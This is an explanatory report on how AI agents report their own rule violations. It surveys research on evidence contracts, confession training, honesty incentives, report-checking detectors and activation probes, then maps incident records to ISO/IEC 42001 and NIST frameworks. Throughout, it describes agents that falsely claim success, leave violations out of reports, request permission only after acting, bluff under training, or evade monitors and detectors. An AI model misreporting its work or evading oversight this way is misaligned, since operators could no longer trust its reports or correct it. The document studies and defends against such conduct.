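| Instructions | False claim of success | Invented detail | Useful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Request for transparency | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
| Evidence contract | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

With the contract, no model falsely claimed success in more than 2% of its replies. The request for transparency was less dependable, with one model still falsely claiming success in 20.5% of its replies. However, every task contained a failure, so the study can't show whether the contract makes models deny real successes. The study also tested tool failures, which differ from policy violations.

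*The Agent Knew* tried the contract after violations, with mixed results. On Muse Glimmer, candid reports rose from 19% to 45%, but false reports hardly changed, going from 31% of violations to 29%. The gain seems to have come mostly from reports that would otherwise have left the violation out. On gpt-oss, the model claimed to have complied in 42% of cases with the contract, up from 16% without it.

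The models' internal states offer a possible explanation. The researchers tried to read the fact that made the action forbidden from each model's internal state at the moment of the violation. This reading scored 0.94 on Muse and only 0.03 on gpt-oss, and the four models ranked in the same order by this score as by how much the contract helped. A form may help a model state a fact it has available, while a model without that fact may just fill the status field with the usual answer, that everything went well.

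Agents also tend to supply only the information they are asked for. In a pilot with programming agents, *Software Delegation Contracts* (2026) found that none of 60 reports had a section on remaining risks, while all four reports in a stricter format that required the section included it. An incident form should therefore include a field for the rules the agent broke, although the agent's answer can still be false.

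### Confessions

Developers can also train a model to report honestly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a *confession*, a second output separate from its main answer. A system message requests the confession, which contains:

1. every explicit and implicit instruction that the answer should have satisfied;
2. an analysis of whether the answer satisfied each one;
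3. any uncertainties, ambiguities and difficult judgement calls.

During training, a separate model scores the confession only on these three parts. The score does not affect the reward for the main answer.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its first sentence as 12 words, but it had 11. In its confession, the model listed the word counts as a requirement and admitted that the letter did not meet it.

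This format makes euphemism harder because, in a confession about the 14:02 email, the agent would have to list PUR-07 and state whether it complied.

On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all cases, including those in which the model complied. The share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model broke instructions. It would be about 7% if the model did so in 60% of cases, and 22% if it did so in 20%. The 4.4% figure therefore isn't comparable with the disclosure rates of 20% to 38% in the previous section.

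Another experiment used a weak model to score both the main answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to exploit this judge in its main answers, so their scores rose while their true accuracy fell. The confessions became more accurate, and by the end they covered nearly all of the model's failures to comply. This is encouraging because developers rarely have a perfect judge.

OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and used relatively little computation and data. Confessions can reveal misbehaviour but do not prevent it, and they are sometimes wrong. An operator could copy the three-part format for any agent, but OpenAI's results come from a model trained to use it.

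### The incentive argument

The case for confessions is sometimes put as making it safe for the agent to report. "Safe" means only that an admission doesn't reduce the model's reward in training, and the argument does not assume that the model fears anything. It has five premises:

1. Training with rewards makes a model more likely to write what scored well.
2. If a single score covers everything the model writes, admitting a violation tends to lower it, so training favours silence or a false claim.
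3. If the confession has its own score, which never affects the reward for the main answer, an admission costs nothing.
4. The judge gives true confessions higher scores than false ones.
5. The model behaves in deployment as it did in training.

If all five hold, the model should confess in deployment even to violations that its main answer conceals.

The first two premises are fairly uncontroversial. The third is up to the developer, but it is easy to undermine. If a developer used confessions to find bad answers and then lowered the reward for those answers, admitting to a bad answer would again reduce the agent's reward, even if the confession were still scored separately.

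The fourth premise is probably the crux. The judge often has no independent knowledge of whether the model complied, but OpenAI suggests that training still works because a true account with evidence is generally easier to write than a coherent false one. That is plausible when the judge can see the evidence, but less so when it sees only the agent's final message, since a false claim like "I emailed only approved suppliers" is very easy to write.

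Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, examined when training with a checker produces an honest model and when it produces one that bluffs. Their tasks included logic problems, school mathematics and finding bugs in programs. The outcome depended largely on *pr*/*b*, the ratio of the expected reward for honesty to the reward for bluffing, where *p* is the model's success rate before training and *r* is the reward for an honest success. Honesty never collapsed when this ratio started above 1, but when it started below 1, honesty collapsed unless training raised the success rate quickly enough. On one task where honesty collapsed, the researchers could still read the truth from the model's internal states, so the model had learned to bluff without losing the information.

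Rewarding honesty too heavily also caused errors. At a ratio of 3, two programming models labeled about half of correct programs as buggy. The equivalent in an incident report would be a confession to a violation that never happened. The models were tested on short problems, not incident reports, but the results suggest that a developer has to measure false admissions as well as missed ones.

One objection to the fifth premise is that training may teach a model to appear honest without being honest. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gave versions of a model from OpenAI's o3 line opposite beliefs about what its grader rewarded. When the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, its rate of broken promises fell sharply, to 9%. The effect also appeared on a task where the model had to report falsified numbers to succeed. A model like this might confess only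 because it infers that someone is grading the confession.

A model that cares only about reward might still confess when asked, because the request itself strongly suggests that it is being graded. But it has no such reason to confess if it can distinguish deployment from training or infers that nobody will check. An operator could test this by giving the agent tasks with known violations, making them look as much as possible like ordinary work, and counting how many violations it admits.

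The other main objection is that an agent cannot report a violation it did not recognise. According to OpenAI, almost all missed confessions were of this kind, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. Stronger rewards for honesty wouldn't help in these cases, but making the model list every instruction might, because it puts the rule next to the account of the action. But if the purchasing agent had only the shortened rule, "write to approved suppliers", and no supplier list, it could still sincerely report that it had broken no rules.

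### Training on small admissions

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, used a simpler method that needs no rewards. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In each one, the model answered a school-level question and then truthfully stated whether its answer was correct. Half of the answers were wrong.

The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a second goal it was instructed to keep confidential, such as sharing the user's location with an outside address while planning a day trip. When asked afterwards whether it had a hidden objective, the original model always denied it. The retrained model nearly always admitted it, and falsely admitted to one in at most 1% of cases. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

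Practice in admitting wrong answers carried over surprisingly well to admitting secret goals, but the goal was written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to repeat text that was still in its context. The model also admitted the goal whether or not it had achieved it, so an admission did not show whether it had succeeded, and an incident report has to establish what the agent did. The training did not make the model less likely to pursue the goal.

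Asking a multiple-choice question and then more open ones recovered more information than asking open questions from the start. An operator could, for example, ask "Did you email any address that is not on the supplier list?" before asking for an explanation.

Both kinds of training change the weights the model uses for ordinary work, which could make it worse at that work, as *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out. The paper instead trains an add-on that is switched on only for the audit. A developer could then make the auditing mode extremely suspicious without affecting the agent's performance.

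### Tying each claim to a log entry

Even a well-trained agent can be mistaken, so somebody still has to check its report. Checking is much easier if every claim points to a log entry. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) splits an account into single claims and specifies what evidence each type requires. Applied to four claims the purchasing agent might make, the method would look something like this:

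| Claim | Evidence required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "I sent the price list at 14:02" | The entry for the email | Supported |
| "I checked the supplier list before sending it" | Two entries, for the check and the email, in that order | Unsupported, because the log contains no check |
| "I emailed nobody else" | A search of every mail call in the run | Supported, if the log is complete |
| "The supplier's approval covered its sister company" | An approval that names the sister company | Unsupported |

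Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that 32% of the claims in real programming reports asserted an outcome, such as a fixed bug. For these claims, a link to the edit shows only that the agent changed something, so the report also needs a link to the test that confirmed the outcome. Because the test has to be recent enough, *Soei* (2026), a system for software development, counts work as verified only if a check ran after the last edit.

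Some claims go further than their source. *TRACER* (2026) labels the relation between each sentence and its evidence as quotation, compression or inference. In an incident report, readers would know from the inference label that "the recipient is a supplier" is the agent's conclusion and does not appear in the mail log.

A genuine log entry can also be attached to the wrong claim. For example, a report on today's email could cite yesterday's successful check of the supplier list. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a *receipt* for detecting such mismatches. It ties together the claim's exact words, the passage that supports it, the version of the source and the sequence of actions that led to the claim. The receipt contains hashes, short codes computed from this material, which change if anyone alters or swaps a part. It exposed 1,275 of 1,280 substitutions. When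 the researchers moved claims between records, the receipt exposed 99% of the swaps, compared with 18% for a citation and a separate log.

A valid receipt doesn't prove that the evidence supports the claim. In one test, a simple check for shared words accepted all 16 claims that the researchers had written to fool it, and every receipt was intact. A better check still accepted 7.3% of unsupported claims on a separate set of examples. Hu and colleagues also assume that the software recording the run is trustworthy.

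Links are also weak because they test only the claims in the report. An agent that mentions one forbidden email and leaves out another can still support every sentence it writes. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) concludes that checking also requires a fixed set of records to reveal omissions. For the purchasing agent, software could start with the mail log and require the report to account for every message to an unlisted address.

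In long sessions, even good links can be hard to follow. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that maps each conclusion back to the actions, files and checks behind it. Ordinary code extracts the records, but a language model groups and connects them, so a reviewer should trust the records more than the connections. The paper demonstrates the tool on two sessions and does not measure whether it helps reviewers find more errors.

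### Detecting unfaithful reports

Most agents don't yet supply such links, so a detector has to find the evidence itself. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied reports from real programming sessions. They first analysed 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them.

| Category | Share of claims | Typical problem |
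|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent declares the task done, but part of it is missing |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The report gives the wrong number of files |
| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | The agent presents a guess as the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | A test result belongs to an older version |

The wrong claims often appeared alongside genuine work. In one case, an agent reported that a new version of some software was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but it ran on the old version because the new one had not started.

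The researchers then examined a separate sample of 435 reports and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37%). "Unfaithful" includes honest mistakes and claims that go beyond the evidence, so the 37% is not a rate of deception or of policy violations.

Their detector, FaithDetector, runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It extracts the checkable claims from a report, compares them with the earlier records using the four categories, and gives a verdict with evidence for each. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the same model was simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. FaithDetector's results are much more promising than those of the lenient judge in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, although its developers acknowledge that their labels may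 share errors with the detector.

As with reports of violations, a larger share of the detector's alarms would be false if unfaithful claims were rarer. If only 1% of claims were unfaithful, fewer than 30% of its alarms would be correct. An operator should therefore use it first on the claims that matter most, such as those about approvals, recipients and containment.

Yang and colleagues warn that training agents with the detector's verdicts could teach them to evade the detector instead of reporting faithfully. Penalising only false claims could also reward vague reports. They suggest testing a scoring method on three reports of the same work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate and one that is too cautious. The accurate report should get the highest score.

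### Predicting a false report

The order of events can sometimes signal a false report before anyone reads it. *The Agent Knew* examined 1,081 violations in which the agent had already seen the decisive fact. When the agent asked for permission after acting, 70% of the reports were false, compared with 8% otherwise. The agent typically worded the request as if the action were still pending. If the approver refused, the agent could then report that it had lacked permission and had not completed the action.

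Differences between models partly explain the gap. Muse asked for permission late much more often than the others, and about 70% of its reports were false whether it asked or not. Among violations by the same model on the same type of task, the odds of a false report were still seven times higher after a late request. A few lines of code could detect late requests by comparing the time of each request with the time of the action it concerns.

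The study also tested whether the model's internal states, the numbers it computes as it processes text, could be used to predict violations and false reports. A *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on these numbers, produced a risk score. Just before the agent acted, the probe flagged 84–98% of violations, depending on the model, and 7–14% of permitted critical actions.

False reports were harder to predict. Given a false report and another report from the same model and type of task, the probe scored the false one as riskier about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is too inaccurate to establish what an agent did, but it could help an operator decide which reports to check first. In ordinary conditions, a classifier trained on the agent's text did better than the probe. But when the agent was instructed to keep permissions out of its reasoning, the probe clearly outperformed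 a monitor that read the reasoning.

The researchers also used the probe to stop violations. The first time it flagged an action in a run, the system adjusted the model's internal states and made it rewrite that step. On later flags, the system asked an approver before the action could run. Across three models, the share of runs that ended in a misreported violation fell from 9.6% to 1.1%. Repeated checks mattered because a single correction often only delayed the violation. On Gemma, 70% of the violations that a single correction initially prevented happened later in the run.

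Methods that acted only on the report did less well. Steering Muse's internal states towards honesty cut false reports after a late permission request from 71% to 44%, but it did not help after other violations. An operator with a limited budget should probably spend more on blocking forbidden actions than on improving reports about them.

The probe requires access to a model's internal states, which an operator using a proprietary model usually won't have. The researchers also did not test it against models trained to hide their intentions from it. Once the agent had written its plan, a monitor that read the plan prevented about as many violations as the probe at the same false-alarm rate. The monitor took about 33 seconds per check and the probe well under a second, so an operator who can't use the probe could reserve the monitor for actions that are hard to undo.

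## What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

A company can seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, to show customers that it deals properly with violations by its agents. ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces its text unchanged. The standard requires a company to respond to its failures, look for their causes and keep evidence of what it did, but it does not specifically require an incident report.

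Editions dated 2026 have the same requirements as the 2023 standard. Standards.ie's *Information technology* (2026) dates the European edition to 18 March 2026, and BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) confirms that this edition has no technical changes. DIN's *Information technology* (2026) lists a German edition from August, also based on the 2023 text.

### Clauses, controls and the statement of applicability

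ISO/IEC 42001 is a *management system standard*. It covers how an organisation sets policies and objectives for AI and the processes it uses to achieve them, not how well a particular agent behaves. An outside body can audit the organisation against the requirements and certify it. The standard has the same clause structure as ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, so an organisation that already follows one of those can extend its procedures for audits and failures to its agents.

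Clauses 4 to 10 contain the binding requirements, and a company can't opt out of any of them. Annex A lists 38 *controls*, which are measures that maintain or change a risk, such as keeping event logs. The company chooses among these controls as follows:

1. It assesses its AI risks, for example that the purchasing agent may send customer data to a stranger.
2. It decides how to treat each risk and which controls this requires.
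3. It compares its choice with Annex A to make sure that it has not missed a necessary control, and adds controls of its own if Annex A isn't enough.
4. It writes a *statement of applicability*, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion.
5. Management approves the treatment plan and accepts the remaining risk.

A company that buys its agent and never trains a model might reasonably exclude control A.7.2, which covers data for developing AI systems, but it would struggle to justify excluding the control on event logs if the agent sends email unsupervised.

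A control becomes mandatory once the company chooses it. Clause 8.1 requires the company to implement its operational controls, monitor whether they work, and consider corrective action if they don't. Most of the standard's detail on incidents is in Annex B, which gives guidance on implementing each control. A company doesn't have to justify departing from this guidance. Annexes A and B are both labelled "normative", which makes them look more binding than they are.

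### Records, monitoring and internal audit

Clause 7.5 covers *documented information*, the standard's term for information that an organisation must control and maintain. It can be in any format and come from any source, so a report written by an agent qualifies. The company must identify each document, for instance by date, author or reference number, and review and approve it. It must also protect the document from leaks and loss of integrity, control changes to it, and decide how long to keep it. For the report on the 14:02 email, this means somebody checks the report after the agent files it, and nobody can rewrite the original entries unnoticed. Tamper-evident storage, which makes any later change detectable, would be a good way to achieve this, but the clause does not require it.

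Clause 9.1 requires the company to decide what to monitor, when, and by which methods, and the methods must produce valid results. A company that counted violations only from its agents' own reports would probably not meet this requirement, since agents often don't disclose violations. A count based on the mail log would be much easier to defend.

Clause 9.2 requires internal audits at planned intervals to check whether the management system meets the standard's requirements and the organisation's own, and whether it works in practice. The organisation must choose objective and impartial auditors, so the engineer who built the purchasing agent should not audit its reports. Clause 9.3 requires top management to review trends in failures and corrective actions.

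### When a violation is a nonconformity

A *nonconformity* is the failure to fulfil a requirement, and a requirement is a need or expectation that is "stated, generally implied or obligatory". Read literally, these definitions make every breach of PUR-07 a nonconformity, because the company has stated the rule. On a narrower reading, a violation counts only if the company failed to do something its management system requires. The internal audit clause supports the narrower reading, because it covers the organisation's requirements for its management system, not every instruction it gives to software.

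The standard doesn't settle the question for agents. The narrower reading seems more practical, because the literal one would make a nonconformity of every blocked tool call. (The word "policy" doesn't help either. In the standard it means the intentions and direction that top management has formally expressed, so a rule about email addresses is not a policy in that sense.)

The 14:02 email is a nonconformity on either reading if the company's statement of applicability includes control A.9.4. This control requires the company to ensure that people use the AI system according to its intended uses and documentation. The documentation limits the agent to approved suppliers, but nothing stopped it from sending 212 customer names to a recipient who wasn't one.

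Now suppose that the company had expected such attempts, its treatment plan named a gate as the control, and the gate blocked the email and logged the attempt. The attempt still violated the policy, but the company's system worked as planned, so on the narrower reading there is no nonconformity. If blocked attempts rose from two a week to 200, however, the company would have to consider whether its other controls were still working.

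A nonconformity can also occur without any violation. A company that skipped its internal audit would have one even if its agents had obeyed every rule. An operator should write down in advance which violations it will treat as nonconformities, because after an embarrassing violation people will be tempted to call it expected rather than a nonconformity.

Clause 10.2 sets out what the company does next. Applied to the 14:02 email, its steps might look like this:

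| Step in clause 10.2 | What the company might do |
|---|---|
| Control and correct the nonconformity | Suspend the agent's access to email |
| Deal with the consequences | Ask the recipient to delete the file |
| Review the nonconformity and determine its causes | Find that the software had shortened the rule and dropped the supplier list |
| Determine whether similar ones exist or could occur | Check other agents that use the same software |
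| Implement any action needed | Keep the full text of every rule in the agent's context |
| Review whether the action worked | Rerun the task several times and compare the results |
| Change the management system if necessary | Require a test of summarised rules before any new agent goes live |

The standard defines *corrective action* as action that removes the cause and prevents recurrence. Deleting the leaked file is therefore not corrective action, even if it is urgent. Adding "email only listed suppliers" to the agent's instructions might not qualify either, because the software could shorten the new sentence just as it shortened the old one.

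When a nonconformity occurs, the company must evaluate whether corrective action is needed, and any action it takes must be appropriate to the nonconformity's effects. It must always keep evidence of what the nonconformity was, how the company responded, and the results of any corrective action.

### Controls with misleading names

Several online guides get the standard wrong. Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* lists control A.3.3 as "Reporting AI incidents and concerns", but the standard calls it "Reporting of concerns". Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained* (2025), written by a consultancy, describes clause 8 as including incident response requirements, but it contains none. NIST's comparison of its AI Risk Management Framework with the standard's final draft is more reliable and names the controls below correctly, but it once labels a control on roles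 and responsibilities "Management review inputs". An operator should therefore check the standard itself.

| Control | What the organisation has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A.3.3 Reporting of concerns | Set up a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's role with respect to an AI system | A buyer reports that managers ignore the agent's violations |
| A.6.2.6 AI system operation and monitoring | Define and document what ongoing operation needs, including monitoring, repairs, updates and support | The company documents who responds to the monitor's alerts |
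| A.6.2.8 AI system recording of event logs | Decide in which phases to keep event logs, at least while the system is in use | The company keeps the agent's run log |
| A.8.3 External reporting | Give interested parties a way to report adverse impacts | The clerk who received the price list tells the company |
| A.8.4 Communication of incidents | Determine and document a plan for communicating incidents to users | The company tells buyers that the agent leaked a file |

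A.3.3 is a reporting channel for people, but the wrong name for it could lead an operator to file its agents' reports there. In the Bureau of Indian Standards' reproduction of the text, the guidance recommends anonymity or confidentiality, protection from reprisals, and access for employees and contractors.

A.8.3, "External reporting", is about receiving reports from outsiders. A.8.4 covers what the company communicates to the system's users, and A.8.5 has the company document its obligations to report to interested parties in general. In the case of the 14:02 email, the buyers are users of the agent but the customers whose names leaked probably aren't, so a plan that covered only users would probably leave those customers out. Laws and contracts may require the company to notify them, and the guidance recommends that the company find out which incidents it must communicate, to whom, how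 quickly and in what detail.

The control on event logs specifies when an operator must keep logs but not what they must contain. The guidance suggests logging the time of each use, the data the system worked on, and any outputs outside its intended range. An operator could therefore argue that a log satisfies the control even if it omits the recipients of emails the agent sent. None of the 38 controls mentions tool calls or delegated permissions, so an operator that uses agents should add its own control requiring logs of both.

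### From the fields to the clauses

An operator that uses a report like the one on the 14:02 email can reuse most of it as audit evidence. The standard does not list report fields, so the matches below are an interpretation.

| Fields in the example report | Clause or control | What they help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 7.5.2 | Which document this is and when somebody filed it |
| Rule, what happened, times, effects | 10.2 | The nature of the nonconformity |
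| Containment, reversibility | 10.2 | How the company reacted and dealt with the consequences |
| Rule in context, data read, suspected cause | 10.2 | The search for causes |
| Discovery | 9.1 | Whether monitoring found the violation |
| Delegation chain, identity, permission on record | A.3.2 | Who was responsible for the task |
| Agent and model, tools available | A.4.2, A.4.4 | Which resources the system used |
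| Tools used, messages and reasoning | A.6.2.8 | What the event logs captured |
| Autonomy by design and in effect | A.9.4 | Whether the actual use matched the intended use |
| Effects, unknown | A.8.4, A.8.5 | Whom the company may have to inform |

The example report lacks three things that clause 10.2 requires the company to deal with: whether similar nonconformities exist, what corrective action the company took, and whether that action worked. These belong in the follow-up report because nobody could have known them at 14:08. Microsoft's post-mortem template would cover much of this, but the company might want to add a field for similar cases, which are easy to forget once somebody has fixed the agent that caused the trouble.

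No clause of ISO/IEC 42001 requires the agent's own account of a violation. The company has to determine the causes, but it can do so from logs and tests. It could delete the two lines the agent wrote and still conform to the standard.

### What the standard leaves open

The standard doesn't specify who writes the record of a nonconformity, so an agent, a monitor or an employee could do it. Clause 7.5 doesn't specify who must review and approve the record either. Letting the agent approve its own report would be unwise, but a company has to make its own rule against that.

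ISO/IEC 42001 sets no deadline for any of the steps in clause 10.2, which applies "when a nonconformity occurs", and clause 7.4 leaves the company to determine when it communicates and with whom. The standard doesn't require a particular format either, and a company could probably satisfy clause 10.2 with a spreadsheet that has one row for each nonconformity.

This openness is understandable in a standard for organisations of every size and type. A hospital that uses AI to read X-rays has little use for a field on delegation chains, and a fixed list from 2023 would probably have omitted much of what people investigating agents now want. But it also means two certified companies can keep very different records. One might record 26 fields with pointers to logs, while the other keeps a single sentence written by the agent.

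A company can fill the gaps with its own requirements, such as a report within an hour of every serious violation. If this rule is part of the management system, internal auditors have to check it. A report filed after 70 minutes would then be a nonconformity, while a company with no deadline could take a week and have none. The number of nonconformities is therefore a poor way to compare companies, and a company that wants a clean record has an incentive to set itself lenient requirements.

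### What a certification auditor looks at

A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. Published in July 2025 as *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification*, it adds to the general rules for certifiers of management systems.

Auditors cannot read every log, so they work from samples. According to the Cloud Security Alliance article, they check that the company has selected and implemented suitable controls and has good reasons for those it left out. They can also ask for the evidence the binding clauses require, such as monitoring results, internal audit results, management reviews and records of nonconformities.

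For the purchasing agent, an auditor might pick the 14:02 report from the company's records and trace it to the mail log, the change to the rule-shortening software, and the test of that change. This would show whether the company deals properly with violations it knows about. To find out whether it misses others, the auditor would have to start from the mail log, pick some messages to unlisted addresses, and check whether each one led to a report.

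Under ISO/IEC 42006, the audit team as a whole must be able to trace signs of incidents that seriously harmed people back to the relevant parts of the management system. If the leaked names had led to fraud against customers, for example, the team should be able to connect the fraud to a gap in the risk assessment or monitoring. Each auditor needs at least four years of work experience in information technology or data protection and at least one year related to AI. One year is not much preparation for reading an agent's run log, so a company with complicated agents should ask who will be on the team.

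Before the audit, the company must declare any relevant information that is too confidential or sensitive to share. The certifier then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without that information. If it can't, the audit can't go ahead until the two sides have arranged access. A company that refuses to show any run logs because they contain customer names may end up with no audit, and would do better to agree on safeguards for viewing them. The certifier also may not advise the company on managing AI or carry out its internal audits, so a firm that designed the company's reporting process can't certify the company.

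*Addressing non-conformities*, a guide from the vendor Sprinto, divides auditors' findings into advisory observations, minor nonconformities and major nonconformities. Minor nonconformities are isolated gaps, which companies typically have 90 days to close, and major ones are systemic failures that block certification. As a vendor's guide, it is only a rough indication of practice. By its definitions, one report without a reviewer's approval would probably be minor, and a complete lack of records on corrective action would probably be major. A violation that the company found, investigated and fixed need not count against it, since clause 10.2 is meant for such cases.

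The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. It must also make clear that it does not authorise the company to label products, processes or services, so the company can't use it to label the purchasing agent as certified. A customer who wants to know how the company handles violations should ask to see that version of the statement, because two companies can hold the same certificate even if only one included the controls on event logs and the communication of incidents.

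## What the NIST frameworks recommend

NIST's frameworks go further than ISO/IEC 42001 on what to record after an incident and how to protect the record. Companies use them voluntarily and can adopt only the parts they need, because NIST doesn't certify anyone against them. However, US law makes some of NIST's security standards binding on federal agencies.

People who mention "the NIST functions" may mean either of two sets:

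| Framework | Functions |
|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Govern, Map, Measure, Manage |
| Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (2024) | Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond, Recover |

NIST (2026) describes its AI framework as a framework for managing the risks of AI to individuals, organisations and society. Its cybersecurity framework covers the security of computer systems in general. Both are divided into functions, which are broad groups of tasks, and each function contains numbered outcomes for an organisation to achieve. Both include a function called Govern, so a claim that a company's reports "meet the Govern function" is unclear unless it names the framework. Citing an outcome's number also shows which framework is meant, since "Manage 4.3" comes from the AI framework and "RS.AN-07" from the cybersecurity one.

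### The AI Risk Management Framework

Each of the four functions contributes something to an incident report, though none is only about incidents. Under Govern, the company sets its policies and assigns responsibilities, including who reviews a report. Under Map, it describes the agent's purpose, users, limits and possible harms. An investigator needs that description as a baseline, and the "autonomy by design" entry in the report on the 14:02 email could come from it. Under Measure, the company chooses tests and metrics and tracks risks over time. Its incident reports supply some of the data, such as how many violations the monitor missed. Under Manage, the company treats risks, which includes responding when something goes wrong.

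Three outcomes bear most directly on incidents:

- Govern 4.3: the organisation has practices that let it test AI systems, identify incidents and share information.
- Manage 4.1: the organisation carries out a plan for monitoring the system after deployment. The plan covers input from users, appeals and overrides, incident response, recovery, changes to the system and its eventual retirement.
- Manage 4.3: the organisation tells the relevant people, including affected communities, about incidents and errors. It also follows and documents a process for tracking them, responding to them and recovering from them.

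Manage 4.3 is broader than the ISO control on communicating incidents, because it would call for informing the 212 customers whose names leaked as well as the agent's users. It also covers errors, so it could apply to a forbidden email that bounced. But it sets no deadline, doesn't list the fields to report, and doesn't specify who writes the documentation.

NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI adds some detail through suggested actions. Under Govern 4.3, it suggests that organisations agree on the minimum details for incident reports, such as an identifier, a title, the reporter, the system, the dates, a description, the effects and the people affected. Under Manage 4.3, it suggests recording errors and near misses as well as harm, and checking after an incident whether people followed the response process. The list of details is a reasonable start for a chatbot that gave bad advice, but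 it is too short for an agent, because somebody could complete every field for the 14:02 email without mentioning PUR-07 or any tool calls.

### The Cybersecurity Framework and SP 800-61

The Cybersecurity Framework's outcomes are just as brief, but NIST has a separate guide to applying them to incidents. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) gives each outcome a priority and, where useful, recommendations. Security teams usually call the guide SP 800-61 revision 3. The previous revision, from 2012, gave more detail on how to handle an incident, but the new one leaves most of this out because techniques now change too often for a single document to cover them.

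The guide takes its definition of "incident" from a 2014 federal law. An event is an incident if it jeopardises, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system. It is also an incident if it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies.

The second half of the definition matters a lot for agents. The working definition that Raunak and Cihon presented for attacks on AI contains only the first half, which fits poorly when an agent uses its own valid account. The second half makes the 14:02 email an incident if PUR-07 counts as a security policy, even if the email harmed nobody. However, all seven of the guide's examples involve an attacker, and acceptable use policies normally apply to people. An operator that wants to read the definition this way should say so in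 its own incident criteria, which the framework already expects it to have.

Two outcomes concern the *integrity* and *provenance* of records. A record has integrity if nobody has altered it, and provenance if a reader can trace where it came from and who has handled it. RS.AN-07 covers data about the incident, such as the mail log. RS.AN-06 covers the record of what people did during the investigation, which can be anything from a paper logbook to an automatic recording of their sessions.

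For the 14:02 email, the company might do this as follows:

1. At 14:06, software copies the mail log and the run log to a server that the agent can't write to.
2. It computes a hash of each copy and stores the hashes separately, so that anyone can later detect a change.
3. It notes which system each copy came from, when, and under which account.
4. Each investigator who opens or moves a copy adds a line to a second log.

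The first three steps are for RS.AN-07 and the last is for RS.AN-06. The guide doesn't prescribe these steps, but it recommends constantly sending logs to a few log servers so that analysts can combine information from several sources. For an agent, this also means the log no longer depends on a machine the agent can change.

Nelson and colleagues don't expect formal chain-of-custody procedures for every incident, since most never reach a court. They still count all the data collected as evidence, which they define as "grounds for belief or disbelief". An agent's false report fits this definition. If the purchasing agent had falsely claimed to email only approved suppliers, the claim would still be good evidence about the agent, though not about the email, so the company should preserve it as carefully as the log.

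The guide also recommends that detection tools automatically report incidents they have confirmed (RS.MA-01), and that someone then review each new report to verify that an incident occurred and estimate its severity and urgency (RS.MA-02). A gate that finds an unlisted recipient could arguably count as a tool that has confirmed a violation, but an agent's report of its own violation does not count as confirmed because nothing has checked it. A company should take the agent's report seriously and verify it, as it should with the reports from outsiders that the guide covers.

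After that, the company should keep a running record with a summary of the incident, the status and expected time frame of each assigned action, and the next steps. The example report lists what the company had done by 14:08 but not who would phone the recipient or by when, so it needs a field for open tasks. The final document is an after-action report on the incident, the response, the recovery and the lessons learned.

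Under RS.AN-08, investigators should look for signs of the incident on other possible targets, because a superficial search may leave it running undetected. The oversight agent at the University of Cincinnati made roughly this mistake when it removed one package and missed 107 directories. The guide also recommends restricting incident records to authorised staff, partly because they can identify users who may have acted improperly. This restriction would help protect the buyer who gave the agent its task.

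### What an audit record should contain

The outcomes tell a company to keep logs, but not what to put in each entry. For that, Nelson and colleagues point to mappings between the framework and SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. Its control AU-3 sets out what an audit record, meaning a log entry here, has to establish. The purchasing agent's email would meet it like this:

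| AU-3 element | Entry for the 14:02 email |
|---|---|
| What type of event occurred | Message sent |
| When it occurred | 14:02:00 on 14 September 2026 |
| Where it occurred | The company's mail server |
| Its source | The purchasing agent's mail tool |
| Its outcome | The recipient's server accepted the message |
| Who or what was involved | The agent's mail account, the unlisted address, the price list |

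This is already better than some agent logs. With OpenTelemetry's default settings, for example, the last row might not contain the address.

An audit record can satisfy AU-3 and still mislead, for example by naming the buyer when the agent had used the buyer's account. AU-3 doesn't require the record to include the rule that was broken, the delegation chain or the material the agent had read. An optional addition to the control, AU-3(1), lets an organisation specify extra information for its records, and an operator could use it to require all three.

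NIST is also adapting the catalogue to AI through *overlays*, sets of controls tailored to a particular use. In slides for a spring 2026 working session, NIST (2026) says the controls for securing AI systems will be largely similar to those for any other software. This seems right for AU-3, since all six of its elements make sense for a tool call. The operator's main work is to make sure that every tool call produces a log entry.

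### Control incidents and near misses

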